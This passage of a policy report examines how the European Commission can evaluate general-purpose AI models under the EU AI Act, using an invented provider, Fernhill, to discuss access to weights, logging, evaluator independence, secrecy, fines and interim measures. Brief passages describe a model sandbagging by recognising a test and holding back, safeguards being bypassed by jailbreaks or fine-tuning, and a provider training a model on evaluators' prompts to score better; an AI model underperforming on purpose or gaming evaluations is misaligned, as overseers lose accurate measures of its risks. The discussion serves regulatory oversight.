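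With ordinary API access, the evaluators would see only the 6% score. In that run, the filters block 131 of the requests and the model refuses another 45. It attempts the remaining 24 and succeeds in 12. The evaluators can probably tell that the safeguards are lowering the score, but not what the model could do without them. The model succeeds in half of its attempts, but those may be the easiest tasks.

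The 62% score shows how much capability the safeguards are holding back. The 56-percentage-point gap is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error with 200 tasks is about 3 points for the lower score and 7 for the higher one. The 6% score describes what an ordinary customer can do with the model, and the 62% score is a rough guide to what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights.

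The evaluators might find part of this gap through ordinary API access if they discovered a good jailbreak. Failing to find one would not prove much, since someone else might succeed later. Source code and server access would show them the filters but would not produce a score. With the weights, they could fine-tune the model themselves and reach 59%, even if Fernhill had no helpful-only version to give them.

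Documents might reveal the gap too. The Code of Practice requires signatories to compare a model's risks with safeguards in place against its risks when evaluators have drawn out its full abilities. If Fernhill had signed the Code, its report to the AI Office should contain a figure close to 62%, so the evaluators would be checking a number the AI Office already had.

Sandbagging would make the case harder. If the helpful-only version recognised the test and held back, it might also score only 17%, and the evaluators could wrongly conclude that the safeguards were hiding very little. The chain of thought might reveal the sandbagging. If it did not, the evaluators would need to fine-tune the model or study its activations, and neither method is certain to work.

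The difference between the first and second rows resembles the one between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two models have identical weights, according to a discussion of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on the blog rud.is (2026). Fable 5 has more extensive filters, while Mythos 5 was available only by invitation because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Tests of Fable 5 through its public API would therefore measure the model and its filters together.

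The Implementing Regulation, including Article 2, doesn't expressly mention versions without safeguards, although Uuk asked the Commission to make clear that it could demand both these and the version on sale. The Commission could still rely on employee-level access if Fernhill's staff use the helpful-only version, or on the rule against constraints that impede an evaluation. Fernhill might reply that the helpful-only version has different weights and was never on the EU market, so it is not the model under evaluation. That argument would be much weaker for the version in the second row, which is the same model with only the filters off.

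### What the Code of Practice gives evaluators

The Code of Practice is more explicit about versions without safeguards. Measure 3.5, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both where available. The rule covers monitoring after release and does not apply if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a risk assessment.

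BSA cited Measure 3.5 as a reason to remove weights from the Implementing Regulation. It said the Code does not require signatories to give evaluators access to weights, and instead permits API access, on-premise testing or secure hardware environments. It wanted the Commission to keep to the same standard.

As BSA says, the Code does not oblige a company to hand over its weights. But BSA's summary omits a fourth option in Measure 3.5, publishing the weights for anyone to download. More importantly, it omits Appendix 3.4, which applies to full evaluations, including those before release. Evaluation teams must have adequate access, which can include, "as appropriate", activations, gradients (which show how changes to the weights would affect the model's output) and logits (the raw scores behind the log-probabilities). Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent evaluators. That wording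 and the requirement to take security risks into account leave companies considerable discretion, but the Code still provides for tests that go deeper than prompts and answers.

The comparison with the Implementing Regulation also has limits, because under the Code companies choose the outside evaluators and decide what access is adequate. If the Commission could demand no more access than the Code offers, it would have trouble checking whether a company had judged adequacy correctly.

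Charnock and colleagues read the Code as setting three standards for access. They equate "best practice" with black-box access, "the state of the art" with grey-box access, and "more innovative" methods with white-box access. They think leading companies could already provide grey-box access without much security risk. They acknowledge that others may read the Code differently, and the Implementing Regulation does not adopt their levels. The levels may still help the AI Office when it has to explain why a particular depth of access is appropriate.

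Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The Code also prohibits signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of independent evaluators' test runs without express permission. The industry groups strongly opposed the Commission on a similar point.

### Switching off the provider's logs

Companies normally log who uses their systems and how. Under Article 2(3) of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, but only to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

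The March 2026 draft, which PPC Land quotes, already contained this limit, so it was not a concession to industry. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes the draft in the same way, and BSA and CCIA Europe criticised the power without mentioning the limit. The draft allowed the Commission to have logging measures "disabled and removed", while the final text says only "disable". A provider can turn a disabled log back on after the evaluation, whereas "removed" might have meant uninstalling the software.

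The Future of Life Institute supported the power. Uuk argued that without it, a provider could watch the Commission's tests and adapt the model's behaviour to them. If Fernhill could read the evaluators' prompts, for example, it could train the model to refuse those exact requests. The model would then score better without becoming much safer. Uuk does not cite a case of a provider doing this, but test questions are hard to reuse once a provider has seen them.

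The industry groups were worried about security and accountability. BSA said Article 92 provided no basis for the power, and that without logs a provider could not verify that evaluators had used its code, weights or servers only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe added that turning off logs could conflict with the Article 55 duty to protect models against cyberattacks, and with requirements from data protection, cybersecurity and financial regulators. Instead, BSA wanted the parties to agree on a logging protocol, and CCIA Europe suggested confidentiality commitments and controlled environments in which logging would continue.

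Separating two kinds of logs could settle much of this dispute. A content log records the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers, which a provider would need to prepare for the test. An access log records which account connected, when, and which files it opened or copied. Charnock and colleagues recommend access logs as a safeguard when outsiders get deeper access.

The Code's ban on storing inputs and outputs concerns content logs. OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, all BSA members, have signed the Code, so they have already accepted a similar restriction for independent evaluators. Article 2(3) is broader because it covers any logging that could record the Commission's access. But the Commission would have to show why an access log threatened the evaluation before it could have the log disabled. In most cases, it could probably keep its prompts secret and still leave the provider a record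 of connections and copied files. Separating content from access records is harder for tests inside the model, where a list of the components that evaluators opened might reveal what they were looking for.

A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents outsiders cannot read, may also let evaluators test a model without seeing its weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way. The parties first approved the code that would run in the enclave and used a hardware check to confirm that it was the agreed code. The encrypted test prompts and the model's weights then entered the enclave. Google did not see the prompts, AVERI did not see the weights, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

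With a set-up like this, a provider could log every connection without learning what the evaluators asked. But AVERI's pilot tested prompts and answers on one of Google's smaller models. Evaluators who want to fine-tune a much larger model or study its activations would need an enclave that can handle far more computation. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such tools still had to become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators could rely on them at scale.

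## Who examines the model and how its secrets are protected

The AI Office can evaluate a model with its own staff, or the European Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. Under Article 4 of its Implementing Regulation, the Commission can invite applications and keep the successful candidates on a list, from which it can later choose experts without a new selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or hire a contractor under the EU's procurement rules.

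The AI Office already buys technical help. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes a contract covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. FAR.AI, the AI safety research organisation leading the consortium, will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio (2026), another member, is developing the biological tests. The contract is for technical assistance and does not appoint anyone to evaluate a particular company's model under Article 92. But the AI Office could use the same tests in such an evaluation, and the same organisations would be obvious candidates to run them.

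### Panel members as evaluators

The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's 60 members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most of them work in academia. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Yoshua Bengio is a member. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which leaves at most 12 places for people from other countries. Based on the nationalities the Commission lists, 11 of these places are filled, two of them by Americans.

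Article 92(2), in the European Commission's consolidated text, expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel to evaluate models, although the Act does not give that task to the panel as a body. CCIA Europe objected to these direct appointments in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), arguing that the panel's job under the Act is to warn and advise the AI Office, not to evaluate models.

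CCIA Europe's concern about impartiality is harder to dismiss. In Fernhill's case, 34 members voted for a qualified alert about the model. One of them could then become the model's evaluator and test a suspicion that he or she had already endorsed. Under the European Commission's panel regulation, when the Commission appoints a member as an evaluator, it must consider whether the appointment would compromise that member's current work for the panel, and reassign the panel work if so. The rule doesn't require the Commission to consider whether the panel work would compromise the evaluation. The Commission could avoid the problem by choosing one of the 26 members who did not vote for the alert.

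### The independence test

Every appointed expert must meet the three criteria set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*: expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and an ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Article 3 of the Implementing Regulation lists what the Commission must take into account when it judges independence:

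- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources
- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission
- contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

The Commission has to consider these ties, and the words "at least" let it look back further than 12 months, but no tie automatically disqualifies an expert. This flexibility matters because the most experienced evaluators usually gained that experience by working with the companies. METR, for example, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic in September 2026. If a contract governed that work, the Commission would have to consider it until September 2027, even if it wanted METR to examine another company's model.

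The expert must stay independent throughout the appointment and make a declaration of interest covering anything that could compromise that independence or that others could reasonably think compromises it, including the circumstances of close family members. Uuk had criticised the draft for not requiring a declaration, and for a test that focused on contracts and left out research funding, free computing access and seats on advisory boards. Experts would now probably have to declare these too, although the regulation does not specify what the Commission should do about them.

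A provider can submit "reasoned observations" if it believes that an expert fails the criteria. CCIA Europe wanted a formal right to object, since a company may know about an expert's links to competitors or past lawsuits when the Commission does not. The final text gives providers a much weaker right. It provides for observations on experts whom the Commission has already appointed, and it does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers them. The Commission may end an appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the provider's point, but even then the text does not oblige it to. (This clause also contains a drafting error, because it refers to observations under paragraph 4 when they are in paragraph 5.)

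A real veto would let a provider reject one evaluator after another until the deadline had passed. The Commission still has reason to take a well-founded complaint seriously, because the provider could raise it again in court. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that providers would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial, citing a pharmaceuticals case as precedent. It also argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to gain indirect influence over regulators.

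The rules for panel members became looser on one point before the Commission adopted them. The draft, as quoted in ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*, barred members from having "financial or other interests" in a provider. The final version prohibits employment and contracts that could affect a member's independence, and relies on declarations for other interests. It does not explicitly ban members from owning shares in a provider, but they would have to declare them and might still fail the general test of independence. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported significant changes on conflicts of interest.

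Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* defends tolerating some industry ties, on the ground that the best people in the field often have industry grants or testing contracts. It considers this acceptable if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. That argument is reasonable for a panel that decides by majority, but much less convincing for an evaluation by two or three people, where no majority of other members can offset one person's bias.

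### How the rules compare with those for medicines and food

Uuk compared the draft with the rules of two EU agencies that assess products for safety. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Its rules also cover consultancy and strategic advice, even if unpaid and without a contract. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare investments, jobs, consultancy, research funding, intellectual property and other interests from the previous five years. Both agencies publish these declarations.

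Uuk proposed a transitional period before copying these rules, because there are still few qualified AI evaluators. Until 2 August 2028, people could move straight from an AI company to evaluating models, as long as they had no current ties. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. The Commission would also consider ties to the provider under evaluation from the two years before those 12 months.

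Suppose an engineer left Fernhill 14 months before the evaluation and has had no ties to an AI company since.

| Rules | How they would treat the engineer |
|---|---|
| Implementing Regulation | The Commission may consider the job but does not have to look back more than 12 months. |
| European Medicines Agency's rules, applied to AI | The three-year restriction on former industry employees would apply. |
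| European Food Safety Authority's rules, applied to AI | The engineer would have to declare the job, since declarations cover five years. |
| Uuk's proposal, until 2 August 2028 | The job would not restrict the engineer. |
| Uuk's proposal, after 2 August 2028 | The Commission would weigh the job because Fernhill is the company under evaluation, but could still appoint the engineer. |

On past employment, the final regulation is laxer than the medicines agency's rules but, for the first two years, potentially stricter than Uuk's proposal. The larger gap is that Article 3 does not include Uuk's proposed bar on evaluators working for a provider for 12 months after their appointment, which was meant to stop them writing favourable reports in the hope of a job. Article 3 also does not require the Commission to publish the declarations of experts from outside the panel, although the Act requires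 publication for panel members.

The AI Office is developing a separate scoring system for the evaluators that providers hire themselves. It discussed the proposal with 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system would score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for that workshop states that it does not cover the panel or experts appointed by the Commission. Still, a company whose own evaluator scored poorly on independence would be quick to object if the Commission sent someone with similar ties.

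### Duties of secrecy

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying it, including evaluators, to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, such as trade secrets and source code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). It makes an exception for disclosures that EU trade secrets law protects, for example revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

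Article 78(2) limits what authorities may request. It also requires them to protect the data with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only where necessary and under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also binds EU officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave office. The Implementing Regulation extends this duty to appointed experts, so a contractor who tested Fernhill's model in 2027 would still be barred from revealing its secrets in 2030. Panel members must also sign a declaration of confidentiality and follow the Commission's rules on classified information.

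Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has information security protocols or access to someone else's. An academic could presumably rely on a university's or the AI Office's systems. CCIA Europe thought the draft was too weak because it only required the Commission to "take into account" whether an expert had such protocols. The final text adds the duty to assess them and requires the expert to maintain "appropriate" protocols throughout. It doesn't define "appropriate" or set stricter standards for someone handling a model's weights than for someone sending it prompts.

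CCIA Europe also asked for experts to delete data when their contracts end. The final regulation largely provides for this by applying Article 78(2) to them, which includes a duty to delete data that is no longer needed. The association also worried that the same expert might evaluate competing companies and leak one's secrets to another. The regulation still allows such appointments, though the Commission must consider the expert's previous ones.

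If an expert's security fails, the Commission may end the appointment. That would stop further access, but could not undo a leak.

### When another company's lawyers can see the file

A provider facing a possible fine needs to see the evidence against it, but some of that evidence may contain another company's secrets. Articles 8 and 9 of the Implementing Regulation are meant to reconcile these interests. For example, the Commission might open proceedings against Fernhill and ask Tidewater, an invented competitor, for its safety test results to compare the two companies' practices.

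1. The Commission tells Tidewater that others may gain access to its documents and asks it to mark its secrets. It can set a deadline for Tidewater to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If Tidewater fails to do so, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential.
2. The Commission sends Fernhill its preliminary findings. Before this point, Fernhill has no right to see the file.
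3. Fernhill requests access and receives every document that the findings mention, with Tidewater's secrets redacted.
4. Fernhill names a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. The Commission sets the terms of disclosure, and these advisers can then read the documents on the file without redactions, possibly only at the Commission's premises. They may not pass on what they read to Fernhill.
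5. Within a week of gaining access, the advisers can ask for a version of a document that Fernhill itself may read, or for more advisers to see the original. The Commission can agree only in exceptional cases, if this is indispensable to Fernhill's defence. It first asks Tidewater to consent, and decides the terms itself if Tidewater refuses.

Tidewater may also disagree with the Commission about what counts as secret. If the Commission plans to disclose something that Tidewater has marked as confidential, Tidewater has one week to object. The Commission can then adopt a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the information, which gives Tidewater a little time to go to court. CCIA Europe said one week to object was too short when many documents are disputed, and asked for extensions. The final regulation kept the one-week limit, and the general rule on extensions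 probably does not help, since it covers only time limits that the Commission sets.

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside advisers if the likely harm to Tidewater outweighs the document's importance to Fernhill's defence. Fernhill also has no right to see the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the Scientific Panel.

The advisers cannot be Fernhill's employees at the time the Commission sets the terms of disclosure. If they join Fernhill or a company in the same market during the investigation or the next three years, they must inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. The regulation does not forbid the move, even though an engineer who has studied a competitor's source code will still remember it. CCIA Europe wanted to limit access to people with a need to know. The Commission can still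 partly address that concern through the terms of disclosure, for example by letting advisers read source code only in a supervised room.

These rules mainly put documents and code at risk. If evaluators test a model on its provider's own servers, the file will contain their results but need not contain the model's weights.

### The risk of weight theft

The companies' security objection is strongest for model weights. Whoever steals them can remove the model's safeguards, and the owner cannot recall or update the stolen copy. BSA describes weights as high-value targets for state-level attackers and organised crime, so an evaluator's computer may have to withstand attacks by an intelligence service.

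BSA cites *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, which catalogued 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights. The report recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. An access decision that sent a copy to the AI Office or its contractors would increase the number of both. The catalogue is also more than two years old, and models such as Claude Mythos 5 can now carry out cyberattacks themselves, so attackers probably have more help than Nevo and colleagues assumed.

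Extra copies of a model's weights can make theft considerably more likely, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance of stealing the weights from the provider in a given year. Suppose also that the Commission and two contractors each keep a copy for the whole year, with weaker security and a 5% chance of theft. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95³, or about 16%, which is eight times the chance with the provider's copy alone.

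Most of the increase comes from how long the copies exist. If the Commission and the contractors delete them after three weeks, and the risk is spread evenly over the year, the total falls to about 3%. The duty to delete data can therefore reduce the risk substantially, provided the evaluators don't keep a copy for repeat tests. But even a small increase in risk is hard to justify if the same test could run without a new copy.

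### Testing a model without making another copy

Evaluators could work at the provider's premises, on computers that already hold the weights. They could also use a secure remote connection to those computers, or run their tests in a protected enclave, as AVERI did with one of Google's smaller models. BSA itself had suggested similar arrangements. Protecting the weights is hardly a concern for open-weight models, since anyone can already download them.

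None of these methods eliminates the risk. Evaluators at the provider's premises are new insiders whom an intelligence service could bribe or blackmail. A remote connection gives attackers another way in and can take time to arrange. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait for a secure connection to Claude Mythos.

Working on the provider's computers also makes the evaluators more dependent on the company they are checking. They need a way to confirm that the model they are testing is the one customers use, and that nobody is reading their prompts. An enclave with a hardware check can help with both, at least in simpler tests. A provider could also use security rules to obstruct the work, for example by limiting evaluators to two hours a day in a locked room. That would probably breach the rule against constraints that materially impede an evaluation.

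The AI Office is exploring a version of on-site testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 announced an online workshop for January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office asks what evaluators should be allowed to publish and whether cooling-off periods and rotation would protect their independence. Rotation makes sense because evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. The call does not link these evaluations to Article 92, so they may remain voluntary for providers.

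The law permits all of these methods but does not expressly require any of them. The Commission can use the conditions in an access decision to keep the weights on the provider's servers. For information shared in real time through an API, the Commission may also invite the provider to propose another method. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft gave providers no chance to suggest a secure method. The Implementing Regulation provides for lawyers to read documents at the Commission's premises, but it does not mention testing at the provider's premises or in secure hardware.

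A provider that wanted to keep its weights on its own servers could still rely on Article 78(2). If evaluators could run the same tests there, the provider could argue that a copy was not "strictly necessary", and that sending one to a less secure site would not meet the requirement for adequate cybersecurity measures. This argument looks strong where on-site testing works equally well. The Commission could have avoided the dispute by making on-site or remote testing the default for weights, and allowing itself a copy only when a provider obstructed the tests or could not support them.

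## What a provider risks by refusing

If Fernhill decides that the access decision of 11 May 2027 goes too far and lets the 1 June deadline pass without opening its model, the Commission can fine it and try to get the model off the European market. The Commission cannot take access itself, because the AI Act gives it no power to search a provider's offices to examine a model, and Fernhill's servers are in the United States.

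### The maximum fine

The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the fining rule, allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- fails to supply documents or information requested under Article 91, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
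- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The maximum fine in every case is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only providers can receive these fines, so Fernhill's representative in Dublin would not have to pay.

Christoph understated the maximum fine in May 2026, writing that a provider that ignores an information request or denies access risks 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures probably come from Article 99(5), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. That article concerns misleading information given to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems. Since July 2026, the AI Office has also been able to apply it to companies that mislead the Office about AI systems built on their own models,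 but it does not cover a refusal to give access to a model.

The difference is large, as the figures for Fernhill and its competitor Tidewater show. Both turnovers are invented.

| | Fernhill | Tidewater |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €40 billion | €200 million |
| 3% of turnover | €1.2 billion | €6 million |
| Maximum fine for refusing access | €1.2 billion | €15 million |
| Maximum fine as a share of turnover | 3% | 7.5% |
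| Maximum according to Christoph's figures | €400 million | €7.5 million |

The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, and is harshest for the smallest. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion. Other EU laws set higher maximums, at 4% of turnover under the General Data Protection Regulation and 6% under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

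Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover but does not specify whether this includes the rest of its corporate group. That could matter a great deal if a small subsidiary of a large company develops the model. Christoph's example assumes that the whole group's turnover counts, and the Commission would probably argue the same.

The Commission can impose less than the maximum fine. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It would presumably fine Fernhill far more for flatly refusing access after a hospital attack than for providing a connection two weeks late.

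Many refusals may be partial. If the Commission demanded weights and Fernhill offered only an API, Fernhill could argue that it had given access to "the general-purpose AI model", which is all that Article 101 mentions. The Commission could reply that the Implementing Regulation requires access to every element needed for the evaluation. The Commission's argument is probably better, but Fernhill's offer might still reduce the fine.

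### The missing daily penalty

A single fine may not end a refusal, because a company that has already paid has less reason to give in. EU law often addresses this with periodic penalty payments, which build up until the company complies. Article 101 mentions such payments in its rules on setting the amount of a penalty, and the European Commission's Implementing Regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits. But neither text states when the Commission may impose them or how high they can be.

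Uuk pointed out that the draft lacked express rules on periodic penalties, which the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act both have, and asked the Commission to add them. The final regulation did not. A court would probably reject a penalty that has neither grounds nor a maximum in law, so the Commission can't rely on periodic penalties at present. It could instead adopt a new access decision and impose another fine if the provider refused again. Article 101 does not rule this out, though the provider would no doubt object that it was being punished twice.

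The rules for AI systems are much clearer. Under the EU's Digital Omnibus, a company that obstructs an investigation of a system built on its own model can be charged up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For Fernhill, whose average daily turnover is about €110 million, that would be up to about €5.5 million a day. At that rate, the total would reach €1.2 billion, the maximum one-off fine, after 219 days. The AI Office can also inspect the company's premises in the EU. It could use these powers to check whether a chatbot Fernhill sells complies with the rules for AI systems, but they do not replace the power to evaluate the underlying model.

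### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal normally means ending supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. If a model runs only on the provider's servers, either would mean switching off European access. A recall is barely feasible for an open-weight model because the provider cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded.

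As with access, the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a "request" for a measure. But Article 93 does not allow the Commission itself to withdraw a model from the market, so a provider willing to risk another fine could continue selling its model.

By refusing access and so preventing an evaluation, Fernhill could also stop the Commission from requesting steps to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may request such steps only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. This condition does not apply to restriction, withdrawal or recall, so the Commission could still request these measures, even though they are harsher.

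The Commission would have to show that any restriction or recall was necessary and appropriate. In Fernhill's case, the hospital attack and the missing test transcripts might justify a temporary restriction on new customers. A full recall would need stronger evidence, which the Commission would normally get from the tests Fernhill refused.

A provider of a model with systemic risk can also try to settle. During a structured dialogue about measures, it can offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can then make its commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. Fernhill might promise to limit its model's use for security testing to customers whose identity it has checked. The Commission should be wary of accepting such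 an offer without access to the model, because it could not tell whether the safeguard worked. If Fernhill later broke its commitments, the Commission could reopen proceedings.

### Whether the Commission can order interim measures

Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it makes a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far points to one. Fernhill's refusal would probably be enough for that finding. To show urgency, the Commission would need further evidence, such as signs that intruders were preparing to attack other hospitals.

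CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete this power from the draft. It argued that the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance regulation allow such measures only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements. It also warned that banning a model could disrupt many products built on it, and objected that providers would have no right to be heard. If the power stayed, it wanted the Commission to add that right and to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the power and added neither safeguard.

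Uuk strongly supported interim measures because failures in a model can spread quickly to the companies and people who use it. Uuk also cited the EU's precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before they have full proof. The Future of Life Institute's response asked to broaden the power so that the Commission could use it after opening proceedings and so that it expressly covered models already on the market. The final text includes neither change.

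CCIA Europe's legal argument is serious. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not amend or supplement it, even on non-essential points. The Commission won that case, which was about a network of employment services, because the Court considered everything it had added to be detail. A power to ban a product is much harder to describe as detail. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt rules on how it conducts evaluations and fining proceedings, but an emergency ban is neither an evaluation nor a fining proceeding.

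A much older case helps the Commission. In 1979 Camera Care, a Belfast camera business, complained to the Commission that the manufacturer Hasselblad had stopped supplying it. Camera Care asked for an order making Hasselblad resume supplies during the investigation, but the Commission replied that it had no legal basis to issue one. The Court of Justice disagreed in *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). Although the competition regulation did not mention interim measures, the court held that the power to end infringements included any interim measures indispensable for making a final decision effective.

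The Commission could argue that its power under Article 93 to request a withdrawal likewise includes a power to impose a temporary one. The comparison is imperfect because the competition regulation allowed the Commission to "require" companies to end infringements, while Article 93 only allows it to "request" measures. The Digital Omnibus also weakens the argument somewhat, since it gave the AI Office express market surveillance powers over AI systems but added none for models.

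The judges in *Camera Care* also said that interim measures had to be urgent, temporary and limited to what the situation required, and that the company had to keep its essential procedural safeguards and be able to go to court. Article 5(3) requires urgency but sets no time limit and does not mention a hearing. A ban of a few weeks, imposed after Fernhill had a chance to comment, might therefore survive in court, but an indefinite ban without a hearing probably would not.

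The Commission may rarely test this. Competition law now expressly empowers it to order interim measures, but Vesterdorf (2019), in *Revival of Commission Interim Measures?*, noted that it had not ordered any since 2001. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the provider for the underlying infringement instead. The Commission would often be safer requesting a restriction under Article 93, which has a clear basis in the Act and carries a fine for non-compliance.

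### How a provider can defend itself

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The provider can request an extension, but the Commission does not have to consider a late reply.

The reply must be in writing and cannot exceed 50 pages. CCIA Europe wanted exceptions for complex technical cases, but the final regulation has none. At the permitted 4,700 characters a page, the limit still allows 235,000 characters, or well over 30,000 words in English. Annexes that contain only evidence do not count towards it.

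The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing or an independent hearing officer. BSA objected that both are standard in EU competition cases and that written arguments may not be enough in disputes about a model's architecture, training or risks. The objection is fair when the Commission accuses a provider of managing systemic risks badly, but it matters less in a case about refusing access, where the main questions are what the Commission demanded and what the provider supplied.

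The Court of Justice can fully review a fine and cancel, reduce or increase it. A provider that appeals may therefore get a wrongly calculated fine corrected, but it also risks a larger one.

A provider can also challenge the access decision without waiting for a fine. Going to court does not automatically suspend the decision, so the provider would have to ask the judges to suspend it. If they refused, it would have to choose between giving access under protest and risking a fine. This choice would be especially hard if the Commission wanted a copy of the weights, because winning in court later could not undo a leak.

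Some providers may also argue that a model released before August 2025 is still in its transitional period. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to record why they think a model is or is not covered. It is unclear whether the transitional period would excuse refusing access.

Waiting is unlikely to help a provider, because the five-year period for imposing a fine starts only when the refusal ends. Once the fine is final, the Commission has another five years to enforce it, and each attempt to collect restarts that period. CCIA Europe wanted these attempts to pause the period instead of restarting it, but the Commission did not agree. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if, for example, the provider gave misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

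### Collecting a fine from a company with few assets in Europe

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation lets a member state help collect a fine at the Commission's request. National authorities could try to seize Fernhill's European bank accounts and possibly the money that European customers owe it. But the regulation provides no way to collect a fine in the United States, where courts have traditionally been unwilling to enforce other countries' penalties.

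A company with no European office and few European assets might avoid paying a fine for years. A company with a large European business would find this difficult, because authorities could try to seize its income from that business. Even a successful seizure would not give the Commission access to the model.

### What leaving the EU market would cost

A provider could respond by taking its model off the EU market, but the Commission could still fine it for refusing access before the withdrawal. The Act does not specify whether withdrawing the model would cancel an access decision the Commission had already adopted.

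For a large company, leaving would usually cost more than a fine. Suppose Fernhill makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, or €8 billion a year, and keeps a quarter of that as profit. It would lose €2 billion a year by leaving, while the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. Even if the Commission imposed the maximum every year, Fernhill would be €800 million a year better off staying. With the same profit margin, leaving would be cheaper only if the EU accounted for less than 12% of its sales.

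Tidewater might decide differently. If it sold €10 million of services in the EU each year at the same margin, its annual profit there would be €2.5 million, and the maximum fine of €15 million would equal six years' profit. A threat to leave is therefore more believable from a company with little European business, although Europe would also lose less if it left.

These calculations exclude any harm to the provider from granting access. If Fernhill believed that handing over its weights could lead to their theft, it might prefer to give up €2 billion a year. Less drastically, it could keep its newest model out of the EU while continuing to sell older ones there. That would preserve much of its income, and European customers who wanted the new model might put pressure on the Commission.

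Fernhill's departure would also hurt the EU. European companies would have to rebuild and retest products that relied on the model, perhaps with a weaker replacement. If the Commission had driven Fernhill out, it would have to consider threats of US trade retaliation. It would also lose its legal means of examining the model, and the danger might remain, because intruders outside the EU could still use the model to attack a hospital in Spain.

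## The first information requests and the dispute over models in testing

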